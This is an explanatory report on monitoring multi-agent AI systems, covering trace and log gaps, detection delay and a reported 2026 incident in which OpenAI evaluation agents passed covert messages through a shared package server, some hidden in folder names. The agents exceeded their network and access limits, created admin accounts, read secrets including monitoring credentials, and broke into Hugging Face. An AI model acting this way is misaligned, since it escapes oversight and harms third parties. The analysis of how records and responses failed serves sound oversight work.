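# Monitoring and auditing multi-agent AI systems when their records lag behind their internal activity

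## What multi-agent systems record and where the delay arises

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model reads its instructions and everything that has happened so far, writes a request for an action, receives the result and repeats until the task is over. The request is a tool call, a structured message that names a function (such as a search, a command or a payment) and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software, not the model, runs the function and returns the result.

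A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share work, messages or infrastructure, whether or not their operator meant them to. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among others, called subagents. In some systems, a developer chooses the subagents in advance. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes newer frameworks that assemble subagents during a run from whatever skills and tools are available, so the participants may differ from one run to the next. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% reported a mature way of governing them.

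People who supervise a multi-agent system rely on its records, which cover only part of what happens in it. Much of what happens is internal activity: computation inside the model, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers (its chain of thought), messages between agents, and changes to memory. An observable action is a step, such as a payment, that has an effect outside the model and that some record can capture. Records lag behind internal activity in two ways. The coverage gap is the part of the relevant activity that no record captures. The detection delay is the time from an event until someone able to respond recognizes it.

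### An invented refund

This example and its figures are invented. A customer orders a $40 kettle and a $400 espresso machine from an online shop, then returns the kettle and asks for a refund. The shop runs an orchestrator with three subagents, one each for orders, refund policy and payments.

The orchestrator reads the request in its first model call and sends one message to the order agent and another to the policy agent. The order agent makes three model calls to look up the order, check the courier's tracking data and write a report. The policy agent searches the shop's refund rules and reports that the return qualifies. The orchestrator uses its second model call to read both reports, approve the refund and pass it to the payment agent. The payment agent issues the money, emails the customer and reports back. The orchestrator closes the task with a third call.

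| Agent | Model calls | Messages to other agents | Tool calls | External actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Order agent | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Policy agent | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Payment agent | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Two of the five tool calls, the payment and the email, change something outside the shop, while the other three only look things up. The order agent's report gives $440, the order total, when the orchestrator needed the price of the kettle. No later step checks the figure, so the customer receives $440.

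### Which software writes which record

Four layers of software can each leave a record of this refund. The application is the shop's own program, which takes the customer's request and usually runs the tools. The agent framework is the library that runs the loop and carries messages between agents. The model provider is the company whose servers run the model. The API trace records the requests and responses that the shop can see. Underneath, the operating system can record processes, files and network connections.

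Wang and colleagues surveyed 90 studies and found that most logging methods sit inside the agent framework or workflow, where the details that identify an agent and its task are readily available. A smaller group captures traffic at a boundary, such as the operating system or a gateway in front of the tools. Boundary capture covers software that the framework does not control, but someone then has to work out which agent caused each action. Only a few methods combine the two approaches.

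Many companies keep records that are much less detailed than transcripts, although a transcript is what most people picture when they hear that a company "has the logs". A transcript is the full text record of one agent's run, including its tool calls and any available reasoning.

### Logs, traces and spans

A log is a list of recorded events. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose log formats much of the software industry uses, describes each log entry as a timestamped message that need not belong to any particular request. For example, a line reading "refund issued, 14:02:27" records when a refund was issued but not which conversation led to it.

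Traces supply the connection by linking the spans of one task, where each span is one timed step. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, every span has its own identifier, a start time, an end time, its trace's identifier and its parent span's identifier. The first span, the root, has no parent. Software can use the parent identifiers to rebuild the tree of spans, even when the spans come from different machines. In the refund task, the root span is the orchestrator's run. The three subagents' runs are its children, and each run's model calls and tool calls are children of that run. The trace contains 4 agent spans, 11 model-call spans and 5 tool spans, for a total of 20.

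Developers also have to agree on names before agents can be compared across products. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* proposes `invoke_agent` for the run of an agent, `chat` for a model call and `execute_tool` for a tool. An agent span must state the operation and the model provider. It also includes the agent's name, identifier and version, and an identifier for the conversation, when the software has them. Token counts (a measure of how much text went in and out) are recommended. The provider field is mandatory but still a best guess, because several hosting platforms imitate OpenAI's interface and the name on the span "may differ from the actual model provider".

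OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing instructions, inputs or outputs unless a developer opts in, and it treats the arguments and results of tool calls the same way. This is sensible because of storage costs, privacy law, and the need to keep what a customer wrote from some engineers who may see how long a request took. For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, the project recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, with a reference on the span. The document still lists a common way of writing that reference as a TODO.

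Traces can also miss tool calls, because application code often runs tools directly, where automatic instrumentation can't record them. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add the missing spans by hand. If the shop's developer forgot to do this for the email tool, the trace would have 19 spans and no sign that a twentieth was missing. The conventions are also unfinished. On 21 August 2026, the software vendor TrueFoundry found that they were still labelled "Development" and had no official release.

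With the default settings, then, the refund leaves these records:

| Record | What it would contain | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Application log | The customer's request, the $440 payment with its reference number, the email | The messages between agents, and so the source of the figure |
| Framework trace | 20 spans with names, times, outcomes and token counts | All prompts, answers and tool arguments, including the amount |
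| API trace, if the shop stores it | The text of 11 requests and 11 responses | The payment itself, and any reasoning the provider withholds |
| Operating-system records | Processes, files opened, a connection to the payment company | Which agent was responsible, and why |

Developers can choose to record more. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a Python package that wraps an agent's functions and logs method calls, model interactions with their reasoning, and traffic with outside systems such as databases, all under shared identifiers. If the shop had used it, the order agent's mistaken figure would probably have been saved. This isn't certain because the package keeps summaries of arguments and results, and it stores reasoning only when the model's answer marks off a reasoning segment. The paper describes a design and reports no measurements of how much of a run the package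 captures.

### One identifier across several agents

A trace holds together only as long as each agent passes the trace identifier to the next. The usual carrier is a short header called `traceparent`. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* gives a sample:

`00-a0892f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-f03067aa0ba902b7-01`

The header contains a version number, the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span and a set of flags. The receiving service reads the header, opens a new span in the same trace and records the caller's span as its parent. Log entries can carry the same two identifiers, which links them to the trace.

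Multi-agent systems do not always link their agents' traces by default. Scale AI's *Multi-Agent Tracing* documents an agent platform on which every agent has its own task and starts its own trace, so an orchestrator's trace contains only the orchestrator's work. Developers join the traces by passing along both the trace identifier and the identifier of the span that dispatched the work. If they pass only the trace identifier, all the spans appear in one trace, but as a flat list that doesn't show which agent delegated to which.

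Queues can also split a trace. Amazon Web Services warns in *AGENTSEC05-BP02 Implement distributed tracing for agent interactions* that a program that takes a message off a queue frequently starts a new trace. Suppose the shop puts its payment agent behind a queue and the identifier is lost there. All 20 spans are still recorded, but 14 are in one trace and 6 are in another. An engineer who opens the larger trace finds an approval but no payment, while the smaller one contains a payment and an email but no request. The engineer can match the two traces by timestamp when few refunds are in progress, but would be guessing when there are hundreds.

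So a coverage gap can be a missing link between two well-recorded events. Wang and colleagues found this weakness generally in the logging methods they reviewed, which capture individual model and tool calls well but capture relations between agents much less consistently. AWS recommends that the application create a second identifier, called a correlation ID, and attach it to every message so that the messages stay linked if the trace restarts. OpenTelemetry's format also allows an optional link between spans in different traces, for work that starts at an unpredictable later time.

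Both ends must also use the same field for the identifier. A final proposal for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, puts `traceparent` in a metadata field called `_meta`. Adrian Cole has proposed the same convention for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects client programs to agents. Without a shared convention, he notes, one side might write `_meta.traceparent` while the other uses `_meta.otel.traceparent`. The trace would then split even though each program followed its own rule correctly.

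Some breaks in traces are deliberate security measures. An outsider can forge trace headers to manipulate a company's tracing data, and internal identifiers can reveal how its systems fit together. OpenTelemetry therefore suggests that companies may want to ignore or clean incoming identifiers from untrusted services and withhold their own from external ones. When one firm's agent hands work to another firm's agent, good security practice may break the trace between them.

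### The gap and the delay in the refund

Suppose the shop keeps its application log and the default framework trace, with the identifier intact, but does not store the text of its model requests. It then has a good record of the two external actions, along with the names and times of all five tool calls and the times and sizes of all eleven model calls. It has no text for the six messages between agents, and the mistake entered through one of them. An investigator can establish that $440 left the account, but not which agent turned $40 into $440.

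Sampling can widen the gap. AWS advises keeping every trace of security-critical operations and a statistical sample of routine, high-volume ones. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the operation, provider, model and server when a span begins, because sampling may depend on them. None of these fields distinguishes a correct refund from one eleven times too large. A shop that classed refunds as routine would discard most of their traces before anything had gone wrong.

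The delay runs from when the orchestrator approves the refund to when the shop responds to it, and it has four parts. The times are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Interval | What happens | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to action | The orchestrator approves $440 at 14:02:21; the payment company accepts the refund at 14:02:27 | 6 seconds |
| Action to record | The tool span reaches the trace store at 14:02:32 | 5 seconds |
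| Record to review | An accountant notices the amount at 09:30 the next morning | 19 hours 27 minutes |
| Review to response | The shop suspends the payment agent's access at 11:10 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

The detection delay, measured from the payment, is the time from action to record plus the time from record to review. It comes to about nineteen and a half hours, nearly all of it waiting. If the system handles 30 refunds an hour around the clock, it pays out roughly 630 more before the suspension. If one in fifty of those involves the same confusion of price and total, a dozen or so are wrong.

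A check can stop the payment only in the six seconds between the decision and the action, either by running in that time or by holding the payment until a person has looked at it. Later checks can only help repair any harm.

The interval from action to record is short here because the payment is a single quick call, but it can be longer. A finished span includes an end time, so the finished span for a subagent that works for three hours cannot exist until those three hours are over. AgentTrace reduces this delay by writing one event when a call starts and another when it completes. It also exports events to the tracing system in batches in the background, and it is designed so that a logging failure never holds up the agent. AlSayyad and colleagues chose this design for robustness, but it means that an agent can act while its record is late. Queues can add further delay, because the span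 for processing a job "may start long after" the span that created the job has ended.

Once a record exists, its review depends on people and on the programs that read records for them. In their survey of operations, Wang and colleagues call current practice fragmented and "predominantly post-hoc". The survey of agent logs by Wang and colleagues compares 27 methods for turning raw logs into something an analyst can use, and 19 of them work only after the run has ended, too late to interrupt the agents. These are research methods, and companies may do better or worse.

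The coverage gap and the delay also make each other worse. At 09:30 the accountant knows the amount but cannot tell which agent got it wrong. The shop spends an hour and forty minutes trying to find out, then suspends the payment agent, which did as instructed, and leaves the order agent, which made the mistake, in service.

### Monitoring and auditing

Monitoring means checking a system while it runs, or soon after, in order to intervene. Auditing means reconstructing past behaviour from evidence, checking it against rules and assigning responsibility. Both may use the same trace, but they need different information from it. A monitor for the refund may need only the amount and the price of the returned item, but it needs them within six seconds. An auditor can wait for weeks but needs nearly everything, including the six messages, the version of each agent, the rule in force that day, and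 the identity of the person who allowed an agent to move money.

Existing formats mainly serve a third reader, the developer looking for a bug. The web-automation company TinyFish argues in *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* that the conventions identify the software that ran, while an auditor asks who authorised it, under what limits, and whether the limits held. Wang and colleagues likewise found that fewer of the logging methods they compared record permissions and reasoning than record inputs, outputs and timings. A shop could follow the conventions fully, switch on every optional field, and still be unable to show that anyone had given the payment agent authority over $440.

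Suppose the shop had closed its coverage gap and stored every prompt, message and tool argument by 14:02:32. The accountant would still arrive at 09:30. The audit would then take minutes, because the wrong figure is visible in the order agent's report, and the shop would suspend the right agent. But it would still lose the first $440 and most of what it lost later. A crude rule that holds any refund above the price of the returned item would have stopped the payment without storing any of the agents' text.

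A fuller record also takes longer to read. At 30 refunds an hour, the shop's agents make 7,920 model calls a day, and each call after an agent's first repeats much of the conversation so far. An accountant can't read all of that in a morning. The shop can read a sample, or it can have another program read the rest and flag what a person should review.

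## OpenAI's evaluation agents in 2026 and the warnings that were not connected

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a program that flagged suspicious activity in its research systems, and staff investigated the flags. Agents OpenAI was training and testing nevertheless left messages for one another from May to July, and in July some of them broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this activity weeks earlier but did not connect them until 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended.

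OpenAI published its account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August 2026. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI itself is the main source on its staff's decisions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but did not cover OpenAI's response.

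### Notes on a package server

In the research environment where OpenAI trains and tests its models, each run had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment with restricted network access. But agents in many sandboxes could reach one shared server that supplied software packages. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted itself so that agents could install software without contacting public sites directly.

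On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it required files on the internet, which the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get the files through the package server, failed, and accidentally left a file there. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the server asking for a copy. From 13 May, agents in other runs found such notes and added their own. They did not need to exploit a security flaw, because OpenAI had given them a shared login to the server that allowed them to write files.

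These agents had separate tasks, and OpenAI had not set them up to work together, but they became a multi-agent system once they were exchanging messages. OpenAI's models have an official tool for handing work to subagents and sharing information with them. The company believes that training with this tool taught the models that collaboration is useful, and that they kept collaborating in runs where the tool was off.

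The notes also remained available after the runs that produced them had ended. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. He reports that training of a new "highly persistent" model began on 11 June and that the model could use messages left by earlier models. This model appears to be the internal prototype that later drove most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

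In late June and July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. No model in OpenAI's evaluations had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Participation could also rise when OpenAI allowed agents more reasoning. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the July board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

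### The signals and the responses

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May (approximate) | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The technical report gives no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
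| 4–5 July | Agent traffic overloaded the package server; responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Staff took the server offline, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared login and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual activity by identities belonging to the package server | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs that afternoon |
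| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, recognised the connection and blocked ExploitGym entirely |

In late May, a team saw agents communicating across runs and agents getting past their network limits, both of which were part of the later attack. OpenAI does not identify the team or anyone the team told. The Axios article *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the sighting among several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

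The June alert is harder to explain because the review worked. The tool flagged the scan, and responders correctly concluded that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. Agents had gained administrator access to that server one day earlier. The on-call staff knew the most important facts about the channel but let the evaluation continue.

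After the outage of 4 July, responders treated the package server as a compromised machine and repaired it. They found an unauthorised user account and other changes that only an administrator could have made. They blocked the flaw that had allowed the takeover, and OpenAI reported it to JFrog. According to Willison, the company also deleted the messages, but the technical report says it preserved the server's storage, so a copy of them probably survived. The incident response leaders did not yet know that the board existed or understand why it mattered.

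About a day after the rebuilt server began handling evaluations, agents set up another message board on it, this time writing their messages in folder names. OpenAI traces the new board to agents of the prototype model, which it had trained while the earlier board and its route to the internet were still available. The model retained what it had learned during that training, even though the repair had removed the messages.

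Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an attacker had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. For the next three days, neither company knew that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

The alert of 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure and, again, not about Hugging Face. OpenAI describes this activity as separate from the chain of events that led to the intrusion. Responders found the connection by following the agents' files. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials they had found, they learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of its own breach. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, that name might have been the next clue, and Hugging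 Face would have had to recognise it.

### Calculating the delay

The detection delay depends heavily on which event counts as the start. The table gives the delay from each starting event to the alert on 19 July at 12:03, using the UTC times in OpenAI's report.

| Starting point | Time | Delay until the alert |
|---|---|---|
| First file that agents are known to have written to the server | 20 April, 07:59 | 90 days 4 hours |
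| First note from one agent to others | 12 May, 17:06 | 67 days 19 hours |
| First known connection to the internet through the server | 26 May, 18:24 | 53 days 18 hours |
| Alert about the network scan | 27 June, no time given | About 22 days |
| First message on the July board | 8 July, 16:01 | 10 days 20 hours |
| First internal data obtained from a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 04:38 | 8 days 7 hours |

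These figures slightly understate the delay for the intrusion itself. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, nine days after the compromise began. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the delay as a week, which fits if it is counted from 13 July, when the attack ended.

For the message board, they are much too long. A team had seen it in use about two weeks after the first note. On 27 June, 46 days after that note, responders identified it when they were able to recommend stopping the run. The detection delay had ended by then, and faster logging would not have shortened the remaining 22 days, which were a failure to act on what people already knew.

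OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A response to the May sighting would have come 46 days before the Hugging Face compromise, and a response to the June alert 14 days before. When responders opened a security incident on 5 July, the compromise was still more than five days away. But stopping the one evaluation that set off the June alert might not have been enough, because the prototype had learned from the board during training. OpenAI would also have had to halt or change that training and close the shared server to all messages.

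The delay continued after the July alert. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the monitoring tool had flagged them. Before then, agents were reading 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems at 14:43, gained full control of an underlying machine at 15:59, and created an administrator account at 16:48. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that agents used them, but a slower response might have given agents the chance to interfere with the tool's records.

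At Hugging Face, agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A security team that reviewed its alerts once every morning could have missed the entire escalation.

### Why the signals did not add up

The agents communicated through the package server, a service that OpenAI wanted them to use. Traffic between a sandbox and the server was normal, and a file written there was not necessarily a message. OpenAI has since dated individual notes to the minute, so the evidence was recoverable. The July board was harder to recognise, because a log could record every folder name in full without identifying any of them as part of a conversation. A monitor would have had to read the names as text and compare them across runs.

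Nobody had a reason to make that comparison while each run counted as separate work. The agent that left a note had not started the run of the agent that read it, so no parent identifier would normally have linked their traces. The warnings also took different forms: a sighting during research, an alert about a network scan, and a server outage. OpenAI drew the security lesson that agents can combine weaknesses into an attack that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

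Tracking only the overall rate of unauthorised communication would not have helped staff much. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the prototype, it found that this rate had stayed fairly level while the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

Many workloads shared the same login by design, so the account name on a request could not identify the run that made it. Investigators used other evidence to trace the June scan to ExploitGym. Withdrawing the shared login in July did not fully fix the problem, because the new board used a part of the server that, in Willison's timeline, required no login. Agents then created their own accounts, and responders removed 22 that had administrator rights.

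Responders had already found the board by 27 June, so these technical obstacles do not explain that day's decision. The alert came from a security tool and went to a security incident team, which would naturally ask whether an intruder was in the network and how to restore the service. Alignment researchers, who study why a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, would be the ones to ask whether models should be helping one another past their limits. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the case "primarily as a security issue" and only later as one of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

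The alert may have seemed less alarming because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, and a responder who sees a network scan during a hacking test can easily take it for part of the test. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the report for leaving out the employees' reasoning. That reasoning matters because the right remedy depends on whether the staff lacked information, expertise or the authority to interrupt an important evaluation.

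*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report about a more general warning. According to the report, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the incident because they were worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The *Times*, which saw messages, reports that executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees are anonymous, and their warning was not about the message board. If the account is right, though, better communication between teams would have solved only part of the problem, because executives can still put a release date ahead of a warning they have received.

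### Changes to monitoring, alerts and shutdown

OpenAI first had to find everything it needed to stop. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the prototype's model family. It then discovered another version of the model with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after responders began stopping runs.

OpenAI's plan for infrastructure monitoring starts with a common minimum for all its research environments, covering identities and permissions, network traffic, and the systems that control other machines. The company is adding sensors on individual machines to detect unusual behaviour and attempts to gain privileges. It is also setting up decoys that legitimate work should never touch, and running automated probes to check that its controls still function. It has removed the package server from the part of the research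 environment where these agents ran. Reducing the number of shared services gives agents fewer places to leave notes, which may help more than any improvement in reading those notes.

On 27 June, on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, addresses that decision with a new rule for alerts. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff together. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

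The alerts now use monitors that examine the models' reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI says earlier monitoring of this kind did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI is also writing a procedure for deciding who must be told about misaligned behaviour and who may stop it. Its triggers include unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, so a responder who found the June board today should have a category for it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and included guidelines for investigating misalignment incidents.

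On 20 September, an internal research model got online from a restricted training environment. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the model ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed. The response was faster than the one on 19 July, although the two times are measured from different starting points. OpenAI had announced its 30-minute targets a month earlier, but its systems could not yet meet them.

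In November the company announced the shutdown system that its August report had described as under development. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central service that tracks every research workload in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works. A monitor sends the identifier of a job that must stop. When the job next requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests that depend on it. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research workloads, and services for customers have separate shutdown arrangements.

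If every step met its target, OpenAI would need about an hour to stop a job after its monitoring surfaced a problem: 30 minutes to issue the alert, 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and 35 seconds to shut the job down. Had the same limits applied on 19 July, the runs would have stopped by about 13:04, more than an hour and a half before agents read the 956 secrets. But that assumes responders knew which job to stop. The July alert pointed to identities belonging to the package server, so a 35-second shutdown would have been of little use during the hours before responders connected those identities with ExploitGym.

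By late October, OpenAI had also moved frontier training and evaluation into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack the boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports the results and includes a section on communication across isolated tasks. By then, the company was deliberately looking for the behaviour that its staff had found by chance in May.

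### How far the case applies to deployed agents

The agents lacked several protections that OpenAI's customers get. The company had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests to measure the most its models could do. It had also left out the instructions that tell its products to stay within bounds, and the second model that can review risky actions. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype behind most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, took part on a smaller scale, also with reduced safeguards.

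OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have flagged the behaviour, and it has tested parts of this claim. Its classifiers for dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses. This is good evidence that an ordinary customer would have had trouble running the test. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards would have detected an escape, because ExploitGym asks for working exploits and these classifiers might flag an honest attempt too.

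In another preliminary experiment, OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product, Codex. With these, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the task could fall to less than one percent of its earlier level. OpenAI does not report whether the agents in the experiment could read one another's messages. The benefit could be greater in a group, since a message board with few posts would attract few readers, or smaller, since hundreds of other agents can use what one discovers.

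The review model is the best support for OpenAI's argument. It examines tool calls that require elevated permissions before they run, and can block them or ask the user. In preliminary tests on runs from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Checking calls before they run can prevent harm, whereas the alert of 19 July came after the Hugging Face intrusion was over. But an agent that uses a valid login to write a small file may not need elevated permissions, so the review model might have stopped the attack but missed the conversation that led to it.

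OpenAI ran these tests knowing what had happened, and they all test only whether a system would have raised a flag. The same limit applies to its claim that its new monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. By then, responders had known about an earlier message board for two weeks. A flag helps only if someone acts on it, which depends more on the new pause rule than on the detector.

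Some features of the case are unusual outside research, since few companies give large numbers of agents hacking tasks that may be impossible, with very large reasoning budgets and the main safeguards off. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have also reported models hacking real systems, but this too happened during testing before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case somewhat closer to ordinary use. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access and, before restoring it, added monitoring of whole runs instead of relying on checks of single steps.

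The weaknesses in the records are much more common than the attack. Companies often let several programs use one service account, and their agents may share a writable document store, ticket system or database. Any of these could carry harmful or harmless messages between tasks while each task's trace looked complete. A company can look for such messages by giving every run its own credentials and recording which run wrote each item and which runs read it.

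Deployed agents may also be harder to monitor because they often need the internet to do their jobs. In May, OpenAI's team could recognise unauthorised internet access because the evaluation agents were supposed to be offline. A connection to an outside site by a customer's agent would not stand out in the same way.

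## Rebuilding the July 2026 intrusion from logs and transcripts

Two groups reconstructed the intrusion after it ended. Hugging Face, working from outside OpenAI, used its own platform logs and some logs that the agents had left on a machine they had broken into. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI, where they could read the agents' transcripts and messages. The accounts largely agree on what happened and when. They differ on how many agents took part and what the agents were trying to achieve, mostly because the groups had different records.

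### What Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to separate likely attacks from everyday noise in security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". Agents had obtained the first internal data early on Saturday 11 July, so detection probably took about two days.

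At Hugging Face, a serious alert on a Saturday most likely did not automatically page anyone, which may be why nobody escalated the first alert sooner. The agents had spread through the company's systems over a weekend, and one of its fixes was to change its alerting so that a serious signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week".

The agents took over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running and used it as their base for the whole campaign. While forcing the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from this sandbox. These logs are the main evidence behind Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary.

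The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. They matched these to commands and to answers that the agents submitted for their evaluation, then compared them with Hugging Face's records from its API and the machines that process datasets. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent and split it into pieces. The investigators deciphered most of it with the help of an AI model.

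They grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, averaging just under three actions each. A replay that Hugging Face published alongside the timeline also divides the campaign into nine phases and two stages. The first stage ends with the takeover of the sandbox, and the second covers the intrusion itself. Grouping makes the events easier to follow, but 6,280 clusters in four and a half days is still about one a minute.

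noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 recovered actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Saturday the 11th, when a paged responder would have been most useful, accounted for 44% of the total.

Hugging Face was lucky to get these logs. If the agents had connected directly from OpenAI's network, Hugging Face would have had only its own side of the exchange. Even with them, it had no complete list of the agents' actions to check the 17,600 it reconstructed against. OpenAI reports that agents also sent some requests by other routes, including through OpenAI's own package server, and logs from the Modal customer's sandbox would not normally include those requests. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also contributed to the reconstruction, so it is not fully independent of OpenAI.

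### Why hosted AI models refused the evidence

Hugging Face wanted AI models to read the logs because it had thousands of events to sort and the attacker might still hold working credentials. Its staff first tried leading commercial models through APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face says the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

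The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. By its own estimate, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A company without suitable hardware or a model chosen in advance would have lost time during the incident. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready beforehand.

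OpenAI's cyber filters also interfered at first with the METR and Redwood researchers' analysis inside the company. At the researchers' request, OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters. Wijk and colleagues call that access crucial to their work. Hugging Face could not easily make such a request in the middle of an attack by an unknown model.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between late July and mid-August. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. By the end, their main sources were about 1,300 transcripts, all including the agents' reasoning text, and 1.2 million entries from the July message board. Most entries were fragments of files, because agents had to split large files to post them. Reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

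The researchers used these records to count 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack. They attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to OpenAI's internal prototype and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face's July summary, by contrast, refers throughout to "the agent". The company knew that the attack was spread over many machines, since its first disclosure had described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. But its logs came largely from one sandbox that the agents shared, where commands from different agents could easily look like the work of a single attacker. From these logs, the company could count the actions well but could hardly tell how many agents had taken them.

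The researchers depended on OpenAI for access. They had to ask for each dataset because they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, and they could not run the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning text, so the report paraphrases many others.

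Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting and editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future. Despite these constraints, the report contains plenty that is unflattering to OpenAI.

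### Measuring what the transcripts missed

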